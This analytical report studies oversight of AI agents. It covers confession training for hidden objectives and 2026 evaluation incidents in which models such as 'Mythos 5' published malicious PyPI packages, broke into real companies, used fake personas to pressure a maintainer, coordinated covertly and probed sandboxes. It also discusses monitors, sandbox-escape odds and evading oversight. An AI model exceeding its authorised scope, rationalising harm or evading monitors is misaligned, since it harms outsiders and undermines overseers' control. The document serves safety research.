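Developers can train a model to report its internal states rather than read those states themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each conversation, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model admits it if it wasn't. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, none of which mentioned secret goals.

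They then gave the model longer tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one, the model planned a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. The retrained model nearly always did, and it confessed in at most 1% of the runs without one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of confessions that are correct, was 0.98 out of 1. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. When the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story, the share of details recovered stayed the same on three of the four tasks.

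Practice in admitting factual errors carried over to such different situations, which is encouraging. But the hidden objective was always in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it could read there. It confessed to what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. An agent that picked up a bad habit in training may have no such instructions to repeat, and may not be able to describe the habit.

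Training the model to confess also didn't make it behave better. It completed its hidden objectives and evaded the monitor about as often as before. An overseer would therefore need to ask before the damage was done, or be able to reverse it.

Confession training changes how the whole model answers, while *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a separate persona inside the model to reveal information the model has. Because the persona is part of the model, it can use the model's internal states directly, which an outside decoder can't do.

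*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to use imperfect feedback without teaching the model to imitate it. During training, developers tell the model how reliable the oversight is in each case. In deployment, they ask it to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching, in the hope that it has learned what a better overseer would approve of.

ARC considered a similar prize proposal, which trains a reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges, labels each judgement with the judge's level, and then asks for a judgement at a level beyond any in the training data. ARC worried that the model would learn how the developers produced the labels, and would behave badly when asked for a level they could never have produced. This worry applies to asking for an ideal evaluator's judgement, because the developers could never have produced that either. To test whether real models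 make this mistake, experimenters can hold back the best available judges during training and check whether the model can predict their verdicts.

### What the AI doesn't know either

All of these methods assume that the AI knows the missing fact, which was often untrue in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that a judge was checking their flags, so even an honest agent would have given the wrong answer if asked how the scoring worked. Somebody could have found out the truth by reading the evaluation's configuration. The agent that forgot its own messages when its container reset is another example of an AI that didn't know the relevant fact.

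Sometimes what the agent knew was also in the records. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their message board, and anyone who read the right transcripts or looked inside the package service would have found it. Asking an agent might have been quicker, because it could have told the overseer which service to look at, and the overseer could then have confirmed the answer without trusting the agent.

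An agent's report of a problem is much safer to use than its assurance that there isn't one. If an agent reports a way out of the sandbox, a tester can try it, but if it says there is no way out, the tester has nothing specific to check and is relying on the agent's honesty and knowledge. An overseer should follow up every report of a problem, but shouldn't cancel the boundary tests because an agent said everything was fine.

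Elicitation is most valuable when the AI has worked out something that isn't in any configuration file or log, such as a subtle security hole in a program that every reviewer has approved. To rely on the AI's answer about such a hole, the overseer needs evidence that the AI doesn't just say what reviewers would conclude. A high score on questions the reviewers can answer isn't enough evidence, because an AI that only simulates the reviewers would score equally well.

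In a better test, one person plants a fault that a second person is likely to miss, and the second person questions the AI. If the AI points out the fault in 18 of 20 such cases, it is doing more than repeating the questioner's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues considered training a reporter on similar cases, where a human operator tries to fool a human observer. Their counterexample also applies to this test. A reporter could pass by simulating a very careful person who checks for every trick that people know, and it would still miss the tricks that only the AI understands.

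## Establishing what the agent believed about its situation

Suppose a manager tells a demolition worker that a house is empty. If the worker knocks it down with somebody inside, the manager is mostly to blame. But if the worker heard voices, decided they came from a radio and continued without looking, the false briefing explains only why he started. To divide the blame, an investigator has to find out what the worker heard and what he concluded from it.

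After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic had to establish what Claude had believed about its environment. Evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access, and its chain of thought often described the real internet as a simulation. The evaluators were mostly at fault if Claude had simply believed them, but if it had seen enough to know better, the incidents also revealed a problem with the model. The main evidence was Claude's own account and, as with eliciting latent knowledge, nobody could check it directly.

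### The four Anthropic incidents

The incidents were seven runs of capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic reports that Claude was told in each prompt that there was no internet access, but that a misconfiguration left the connection open each time. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python packages. The model expected a simulated employee to install the package. Instead, 15 real machines installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Publishing such a package would have harmed nobody in a sealed exercise, and Anthropic thinks it may have been the intended solution.

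An internal research model lost its target machine partway through a task because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the real internet and used about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet, and that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants' exercises. It broke into one of those machines, but stopped when it later recognised a real company's name.

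Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its assigned target. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded the real company's user data and deleted an account. The same company was attacked in all four runs in this incident.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into an outsider's machine. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

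The three models Anthropic studied in depth made different mistakes. Mythos 5 and the research model both said that real systems were simulated, but the research model tested the idea at length, while Mythos 5 never tested it systematically. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. The sentence about internet access can't fully explain this error, since Opus 4.7 had already found a real website it could reach. A list of the systems in scope might have prevented the error.

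### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic explained that the open connection had led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported, so it first called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had done only a preliminary analysis. Anthropic's offline monitor made the same mistake with the Mythos 5 transcript.

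The September account describes two failings. One is biased reasoning, in which the model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which the model continues a task even when this could cause harm. An agent can be reckless without being wrong about the facts. Opus 4.7 came close to this when it attacked a company without checking whether it had permission, even though it knew the company was real.

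Anthropic's revised account is less flattering to its models than the first, which makes it somewhat more credible. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. An outside investigation is valuable because the evidence is hard to interpret, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

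### Reading the chain of thought

While trying to register with PyPI, Mythos 5 wrote that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that attacking the real PyPI would be unacceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When real security scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

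To find out whether the model could have known better, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run separately, without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1% of the time. It had attributed 72% of the results to the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. The gap was smaller for the research model, with fresh copies judging 66% of its evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. However, this comparison covered only the period when the model was actively considering the question.

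The false briefing alone would produce part of this gap. The fresh copies hadn't read the prompt, so they had no particular reason to expect a simulation. An agent that trusted the prompt would reasonably need more evidence than they did to conclude that the environment was real.

A sensible agent that believed the internet was simulated would still change its mind eventually if it kept seeing evidence that the internet was real. Suppose the prompt makes an agent 99.9% sure that the internet is simulated, and each new result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent results, the agent should think the two possibilities about equally likely, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions.

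The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the results are independent. A good enough replica of the internet would produce all of the same results, so an agent that believes it is in one can explain away any number of them. The agent then has to consider how likely it is that somebody built a copy of the entire internet for a hacking exercise, and it is surely more likely that one sentence in the prompt was wrong.

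The chain of thought also can't show what a model leaves out. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 remarked that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. These remarks may indicate that the model didn't care which it was, but it made none of them while considering a harmful action.

### Asking the agent about its own run

Investigators can also cut off a transcript partway through, insert a question from a human and see how the model answers, as if an overseer had interrupted the run. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

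Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and when the model published the package, around action 1,400, it was near zero. The model had meanwhile received more evidence that the internet was real, so a fair reading should have made it acknowledge such effects more often.

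Acknowledgement of real-world effects in the answers also jumped from near zero to about 40% after the second compaction, for no obvious reason. In compaction, software replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary because the run has become too long for the model to read at once. The summary's wording may have affected the answers more than anything the model had learned about the internet.

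Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when asked in a private note that its operators wouldn't see. This suggests the model was withholding something from its operators. But the increase is modest, and the promise of privacy may also have led the model to think it had something to confess, so the 27% figure isn't necessarily the true one.

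When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less when the questioner pointed out that it was proceeding anyway.

Even an agent that sincerely believed there was only a 5% chance that the system was real would have been reckless to attack it. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real system does harm H. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if 0.95 is greater than 0.05 × H, which means H must be less than 19. Breaking into a real company's database is surely more than 19 times as bad as leaving an exercise unfinished.

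The wording of a question can change an agent's answer. Opus 4.7 said that its target was a real company in 89% of answers, and that it had authorisation in 75%. When Anthropic then asked who exactly had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it had none. It probably hadn't thought about permission until someone asked. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the attack, the model raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of runs. An investigator would instead conclude from the first question alone that Opus 4.7 believed it had permission, and might conclude from both that it knew it didn't.

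Confessions of bias have a similar problem. The research model admitted at least some bias in all of its answers, and in 28% it went on to say that the internet was real after all. But in the exchange that Anthropic published, the question described how the model had explained away evidence, so the wording may account for some of the agreement.

### Replaying the run with different evidence

Investigators can rely less on a model's self-reports by editing the evidence in a transcript, running the model from that point many times and counting how often it still does harm. If a false belief was causing the harmful conduct, correcting the belief should stop it. Anthropic tried this with all three models.

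| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet is real | Says the target may be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acts about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host is live on the public internet | Never uploads the package by the original route |
| Research model | The real company's name replaced with a fictional one | Stops in 0% of replays, down from 5.5% |
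| Research model | Its reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | Stops in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | Acts against the company in 67%, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acts in 23%, almost always just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Acts in 0% |

The Opus 4.7 results are the easiest to interpret. The model already correctly believed that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but telling it that it had no permission did make a difference.

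Strong evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did, and it stopped only after a flat statement of this fact. It may have paid no attention to whether the target was real until then, or it may have been willing to stop only when it was nearly certain. In the second case, raising its estimate of the probability from 10% to 60% would change its reasoning but not its actions. Either way, the false belief doesn't fully explain why it kept going, because a careful agent would have stopped long before it was certain.

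In 22% of the replays with the flat statement, Mythos 5 still looked for a simulated way to upload its package. The research model behaved similarly when Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It never attacked the real targets, but it always looked for others it could consider simulated.

The models also tended to continue with whatever they were already doing. Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A correct instruction at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end unless something repeats it.

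These experiments make the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When replayed from the moment it recognised the real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if whatever made it continue once would make it continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

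Giving the research model permission to stop had a much larger effect. Anthropic changed the model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The overseer could have given this permission at the start without knowing about the faulty connection.

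Replays have their own weaknesses. The edited transcript still contains everything the model did before the edit, so the model may simply be continuing a pattern. In the longer replays, another Claude model wrote the tool results, which may not match what a real system would have returned.

### Reading internal activations

A model's activations might show whether it privately doubted what it was writing. Anthropic examined them with natural language autoencoders, the method from the previous section that turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt.

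A second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. Words of uncertainty such as "probably" registered slightly more often in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in similar sentences (8.2%).

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was rationalising when it answered questions. It found a stable signal in 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers where Mythos 5 said that its environment was simulated and its actions harmless. Some of the tool's descriptions mentioned building a justification for continuing, but the tool may only have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated. Anthropic found the signal in 10 of the 210 answers where the research model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then continued. It found no reliable signal in the answers where the research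 model stopped.

These figures are consistent with hidden doubt, but they are small, and the autoencoder's output is sometimes made up. Anthropic regards them as weak support for its other evidence. It trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That reason is reasonable but limited, because these methods were also the most exposed to the mistake Anthropic made in July.

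### The October studies of the AISI incident

UK AISI's incident is a useful comparison because the same model, Mythos 5, attacked real people during testing even though nobody had falsely told it that it had no internet access.

Anthropic's account of this incident also became more critical of its model. In a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, the company emphasised that the prompts did not specifically restrict internet use and that AISI had removed safeguards. It then examined the model's conduct in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the company called the model's use of invented people to pressure a maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty".

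AISI published its own study on the same day, 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the summary that a compaction had produced just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. In it, the agent called the project's maintainers "personas" and used the word "sim". The agent's mistaken guess that it was in a simulation had become part of its notes, and after each compaction it would read the guess again as an established fact.

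The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainers were real people outside the scope of the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

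This is strong evidence that correcting the model's stated belief wasn't enough to change its behavior. However, the researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. The edited summary also still listed attack steps among the things to do next, so the model was reading contradictory notes. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that limits on scope would normally come from a user or developer rather than a summary.

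They also collected 15 kinds of argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and judged them all invalid. In the most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, the model inferred that an AI agent was running the project because it contained a file of instructions for Claude. But human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Another argument was that the date was 2026, but that was the correct year.

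Every invalid argument observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had just been reasoning carelessly, some of its mistakes would presumably have supported the opposite conclusion. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on, much as it had in Anthropic's incident. But an AI judge found that in 18 of the 25 runs, the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found evidence for a link in only one run.

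Other models had milder versions of the same problem. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### A false briefing or an existing disposition

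There is a good case that the briefing was at fault. A true and explicit statement about the target stopped Mythos 5's original attack. Opus 4.7 mostly left the company alone once it read that it had no permission. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times and couldn't. An agent in a hacking exercise also has some reason to think its overseers have arranged whatever it finds, because they usually have.

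The case for an existing disposition is strongest for Mythos 5. It continued while admitting that its target might be real, and stronger evidence that the target was real changed its words more than its actions. It behaved similarly in AISI's test without being told that it had no internet access. The comparison is imperfect because faulty prompts contributed to some, but not all, of the AISI runs that went out of bounds.

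A replay that changes only the agent's information best separates these explanations. If a false belief explains the conduct, telling the agent the truth should stop it. With Mythos 5, this worked only when the statement was so blunt that the model couldn't reinterpret it. In AISI's replays, even 16 clarifications failed to stop the conduct.

Another test is to keep the information the same and change the model. Anthropic replayed the transcript with several models from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back from the next step about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. All of them had read the same false briefing, so the briefing can't explain the difference.

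Training apparently accounts for some of the biased reasoning. Anthropic left certain exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, including ones that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It suspected that they made the model lazy, and its staff found the version without them more usable. It now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained from the same midpoint with more such exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

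The briefing and the disposition both contributed, and for Mythos 5 the disposition seems to have mattered a great deal. By contrast, Opus 4.7 mainly lacked information about what was in scope, and the research model mainly lacked permission to stop. A cleaner test would start each run from the beginning and change only the false sentence in the prompt, so that no earlier misconduct could influence the model.

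### Why simulated replays are weak evidence

Such a test would have to replay the incidents in a simulation, because nobody can let an agent attack real strangers to see whether it will. An agent that says its targets are simulated would then be correct, although the same claim was a serious error during the incidents.

Anthropic built a new set of simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model said that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary runs.

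Simulations can also make a model look safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Opus 5 did so in 1% and Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or this awareness explains the improvement.

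GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case to judge. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, and Järviniemi and colleagues put its attack rate at 32%. In 89% of runs, however, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they may not show how the model would treat a real maintainer.

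Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. One reason is that models also say this when it isn't true. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of the real internal work it examined. A model that misbehaves whenever it believes it is in a simulation will therefore sometimes misbehave during real work.

An overseer can make the test more realistic by placing the "outside" target on the public internet, on a website that the testers own, and blocking every other connection. The agent would then have genuine evidence that the site is real. But an agent that guessed the testers owned the site would be right, so the overseer would have to look at whether it had checked that guess before attacking.

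## Rechecking old assumptions as agents become more capable

A test result applies only to the model that was tested, however realistic the test is. If AISI had tested only the five models that stayed within bounds in July, its decision to leave the internet open would still have looked reasonable.

AISI accepted the risk with earlier generations of models, and that decision may well have been right at the time. But AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider as capabilities advanced.

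### Why the same error costs more with a better agent

Suppose a sandbox has a flaw that nobody has noticed, and the sandbox never changes. A more capable agent is more likely to find the flaw because it tries more approaches and works for longer. It may also be able to exploit a flaw that a weaker agent could not, and it can do more damage once it is outside the sandbox.

The more strategies an agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits the flaw. If one strategy in 1,000 does so, and each try is an independent random draw, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

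| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A tester who tries to escape this sandbox ten times will almost certainly conclude that it is safe, but agents that try 5,000 times will almost certainly get out.

Real tries aren't independent. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so the risk is lower than the formula suggests. If 1,000 tries include only 50 different strategies, the chance of success is 5%, not 63%. But agents that communicate can raise the risk well above the formula's estimate. 5,000 isolated tries would produce about five successes on average, whereas on OpenAI's message board, one agent's discovery was available to all the others. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached milestones together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even with much more time. Because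 the results would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, which an isolated agent would have had no reason to do.

The success rate isn't constant either. An agent usually starts with the obvious approaches and turns to stranger ones when those fail, so its later tries may be more likely to hit a flaw that the designers overlooked. A more capable agent may also choose its tries better. If its success rate is one in 100, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. But if the agent can't or won't use the flaw, the rate is zero and extra tries make no difference.

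### Ability and willingness

These last two reasons need separate measurements because training can move them in opposite directions. In an invented example, an older agent can use 1% of the openings it meets and goes ahead with 80% of those, so it gets through 0.8% of all openings. Its successor can use 50% but goes ahead with only 30% of those, so it gets through 15%. The developer could truthfully report that the new agent is far less willing to break the rules, even though the risk per opening is about 19 times as high.

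Agents' ability can improve quickly. GPT-5.5 completed more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks with the specified flaw as GPT-5.4 did. An improvement of that size would offset most of the effect of a fall in willingness from 80% to 30%.

### What OpenAI's curves show

OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Besides the rise in boundary probing, it plotted how often agents communicated without permission during one training run. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, so anyone tracking only the total number of violations would have missed a sharp rise in serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents.

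According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), cheating has also become more complex as models have improved, although most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website.

It is difficult to tell from the training curves whether ability or willingness was responsible, because the agents were getting better at their tasks while training was also rewarding some of them for going out of bounds. OpenAI measured these trends with AI monitors that it had improved after the incident to detect this kind of behaviour. The improvements probably didn't create the trends, since OpenAI could apply the same monitors to early and late training, but the monitors may have detected the behaviour more easily at some stages of training than at others.

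A third chart shows what happened when OpenAI ran ExploitGym with different amounts of reasoning effort, some far beyond what its public products allow. Agents were more likely to take part in the message board at higher effort, and more training can't explain the difference because they all ran on the same research model. Agents that worked longer did have more time to come across a board that others had already built, so the chart doesn't show whether agents invented a way round the rules or found one. Either way, overseers have reason to treat a bigger reasoning budget as a change to the agent, even if the model stays the same.

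### Newer models that misbehave less

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an AI monitor to look for cheating in hacking tests, meaning actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Every model analysed tried to cheat in some runs, but there was no clear trend with capability, which suggests that capability alone does not drive misconduct. AISI concludes that how developers train a model has a large influence.

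The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. If stronger models cheat in ways that are harder to detect, the measured rate could stay flat while actual cheating rises. AISI also points out that total harm could grow even at a constant rate, since a stronger model's cheating may do more damage when it succeeds. In one test that was accidentally impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The systems were secure enough to stop it, but a model with better hacking skills might have got in.

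Anthropic's simulated tests support the same conclusion. The table adds more models to the results for the hacking exercises with no solution in scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another test, agents doing ordinary software work couldn't finish without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary.

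| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in this group, and it did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. This is good evidence that more capable models aren't necessarily more willing to misbehave. The improvement over older models is less clear. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did, so Mythos 5 may have been an exception to a fairly flat trend. The sandbox test shows a more convincing decline in attempts to leave. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.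 Anthropic advises against giving much weight to the exact ranking, which depends on how its automated tester behaved.

Biased reasoning also declined in newer models. Anthropic ran each model 60 times across 12 scenarios and scored it from 1 (best) to 10. Most of the older models averaged between about 4.5 and 6, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. The decline wasn't steady, since Mythos 5 did worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, which averaged about 2.4. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 to 1.7 during training, so more training reduced this problem, whereas OpenAI's training run had made boundary probing more common.

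The clearest evidence that training affects a model's willingness to attack comes from a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic kept the hacking easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than ability. None of its eight ordinary models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs, while ordinary Opus 4.8, which presumably had much the same ability, never did.

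A model with a good average score can still behave badly in a situation that matters to a particular overseer. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time. An overseer who had relaxed a control because Opus 5 scored well elsewhere would have been wrong in this situation. All of these figures come from simulations, and a newer model may simply be better at recognising simulations.

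### Whether better AI also helps the overseer

Overseers can use stronger models too. AI auditors such as BenchJack already help find faults in tasks, though OpenAI's AI-assisted review of SWE-Bench Pro identified fewer broken tasks than its human engineers did. AI monitors have been less reliable. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, they missed about half of the cheating runs on realistic coding tasks.

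OpenAI's auto-review system, in which one model checks another's riskier actions before they take effect, did better on the runs from the Hugging Face attack. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But flagging an action doesn't always end an attack. When Anthropic simulated what its models would do after auto mode blocked them, Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic expects the blocks to hold because Mythos 5 made only simple changes to its attempts, but an overseer would need to recheck this with a model better at finding alternatives.

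Better auditing can also fail to keep up with more capable agents. Suppose a sandbox has ten flaws, and each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting any given flaw. Agents that make 100 tries get out about 63% of the time. If an AI auditor then finds and fixes nine of the flaws, but the next generation of agents makes 1,000 tries, those agents also get out about 63% of the time.

The overseer has the advantage of being able to read the configuration, run the audit before the agent starts, and remove a connection without knowing what is wrong with it. But the agent needs only one flaw that the auditor missed. None of these experiments tested successive generations of auditors and agents on the same environments, which would be necessary to find out which side is gaining.

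### Which changes should reopen which assumptions

An overseer can't recheck every belief before every run. The assumption register reduces the work because each row lists what would make its belief outdated. The table below suggests which beliefs to recheck after five common changes, and what would justify keeping them.

| Change | Beliefs to reopen | Evidence for keeping them |
|---|---|---|
| New model | What the agent can't do, what it won't do, and what the monitors will notice | The new model fails to get out in repeated boundary tests, and the monitors catch planted violations in its transcripts |
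| New tool or password | What the agent can reach and change | Somebody has traced and tried everything the tool or password allows |
| More time or reasoning | Any rate measured in shorter runs | Trials at the full budget show no rise in probing |
| More agents | That runs are separate, and that rare events are rare enough | One agent can't read what another leaves, and the measured rate is acceptable for the planned number of runs |
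| Safeguard removed | Anything learned while the safeguard was on | The same tests give the same result with it off |

A new model affects the most rows, including some that seem to be only about the environment. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The clean-up may have looked complete before anyone had seen an agent use what was left.

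Overseers can easily underestimate the effect of removing a safeguard because the model stays the same. Suppose one escape attempt in 100,000 succeeds with a public product's protections and one in 1,000 succeeds without them, in line with the hundredfold difference OpenAI measured. Over 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one escape is about 5% with the protections and 99% without. Months of safe use by customers would therefore be little evidence that an evaluation without those protections is safe.

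Trial runs alone can seldom justify continuing to believe that an agent won't do something. Suppose an overseer plans 1,000 runs and will accept a 10% chance of at least one escape. The escape rate can then be no higher than about one in 10,000 runs. To be 95% confident of that, the overseer would need about 30,000 trial runs without an escape, 30 times the size of the evaluation. Removing the connection the agent could escape through, and testing that it is gone, usually takes much less work. AISI (2026) now similarly holds that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

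A test of the environment can become outdated too. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox before the July attack. The agents got out through previously unreported flaws, so the testing may have been competent given what its staff knew. Evidence that a boundary holds should therefore include how capable the tester was. If the strongest tester was last year's model, the overseer has evidence only that the boundary holds against agents no more capable than that model.

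A model in training changes slightly every day, with no new release to prompt a review. OpenAI's message board began during training. OpenAI is now setting thresholds for misbehaviour during training. Crossing one will lead to immediate containment, a fix during the run or a fix before the next run, depending on the severity.

An incident at another organisation should also trigger a recheck of old assumptions. AISI's agents began going out of bounds on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. That left little time to rethink an evaluation, but enough to pause it. There had also been earlier warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts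 to hide what they had done.

### What laboratories and evaluators do now

OpenAI requires more chain-of-thought monitoring for more capable models. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use. For models in its more capable Astra class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. In August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

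A capability threshold takes effect before anything goes wrong, but it can miss a weaker model that is unusually willing to break rules, as Sonnet 4.6 was in Anthropic's sandbox test. OpenAI is therefore right to add triggers based on behaviour, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs.

Anthropic rechecks the model before each release. Its standard tests now include the simulated hacking exercise, the sandbox test and the copy of the Hugging Face attack. These would probably have given some warning about Mythos 5, but Anthropic admits that its earlier tests did not. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain, and tests built from past incidents are unlikely to reveal them.

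AISI requires a reason for internet access. It now also advises evaluators to limit in advance what a capable model could do, on the assumption that the model may try to exceed its task. It is adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended, and is auditing past evaluations for misconduct it may have missed. These measures don't depend on anyone noticing that models have improved, which AISI failed to do before July.

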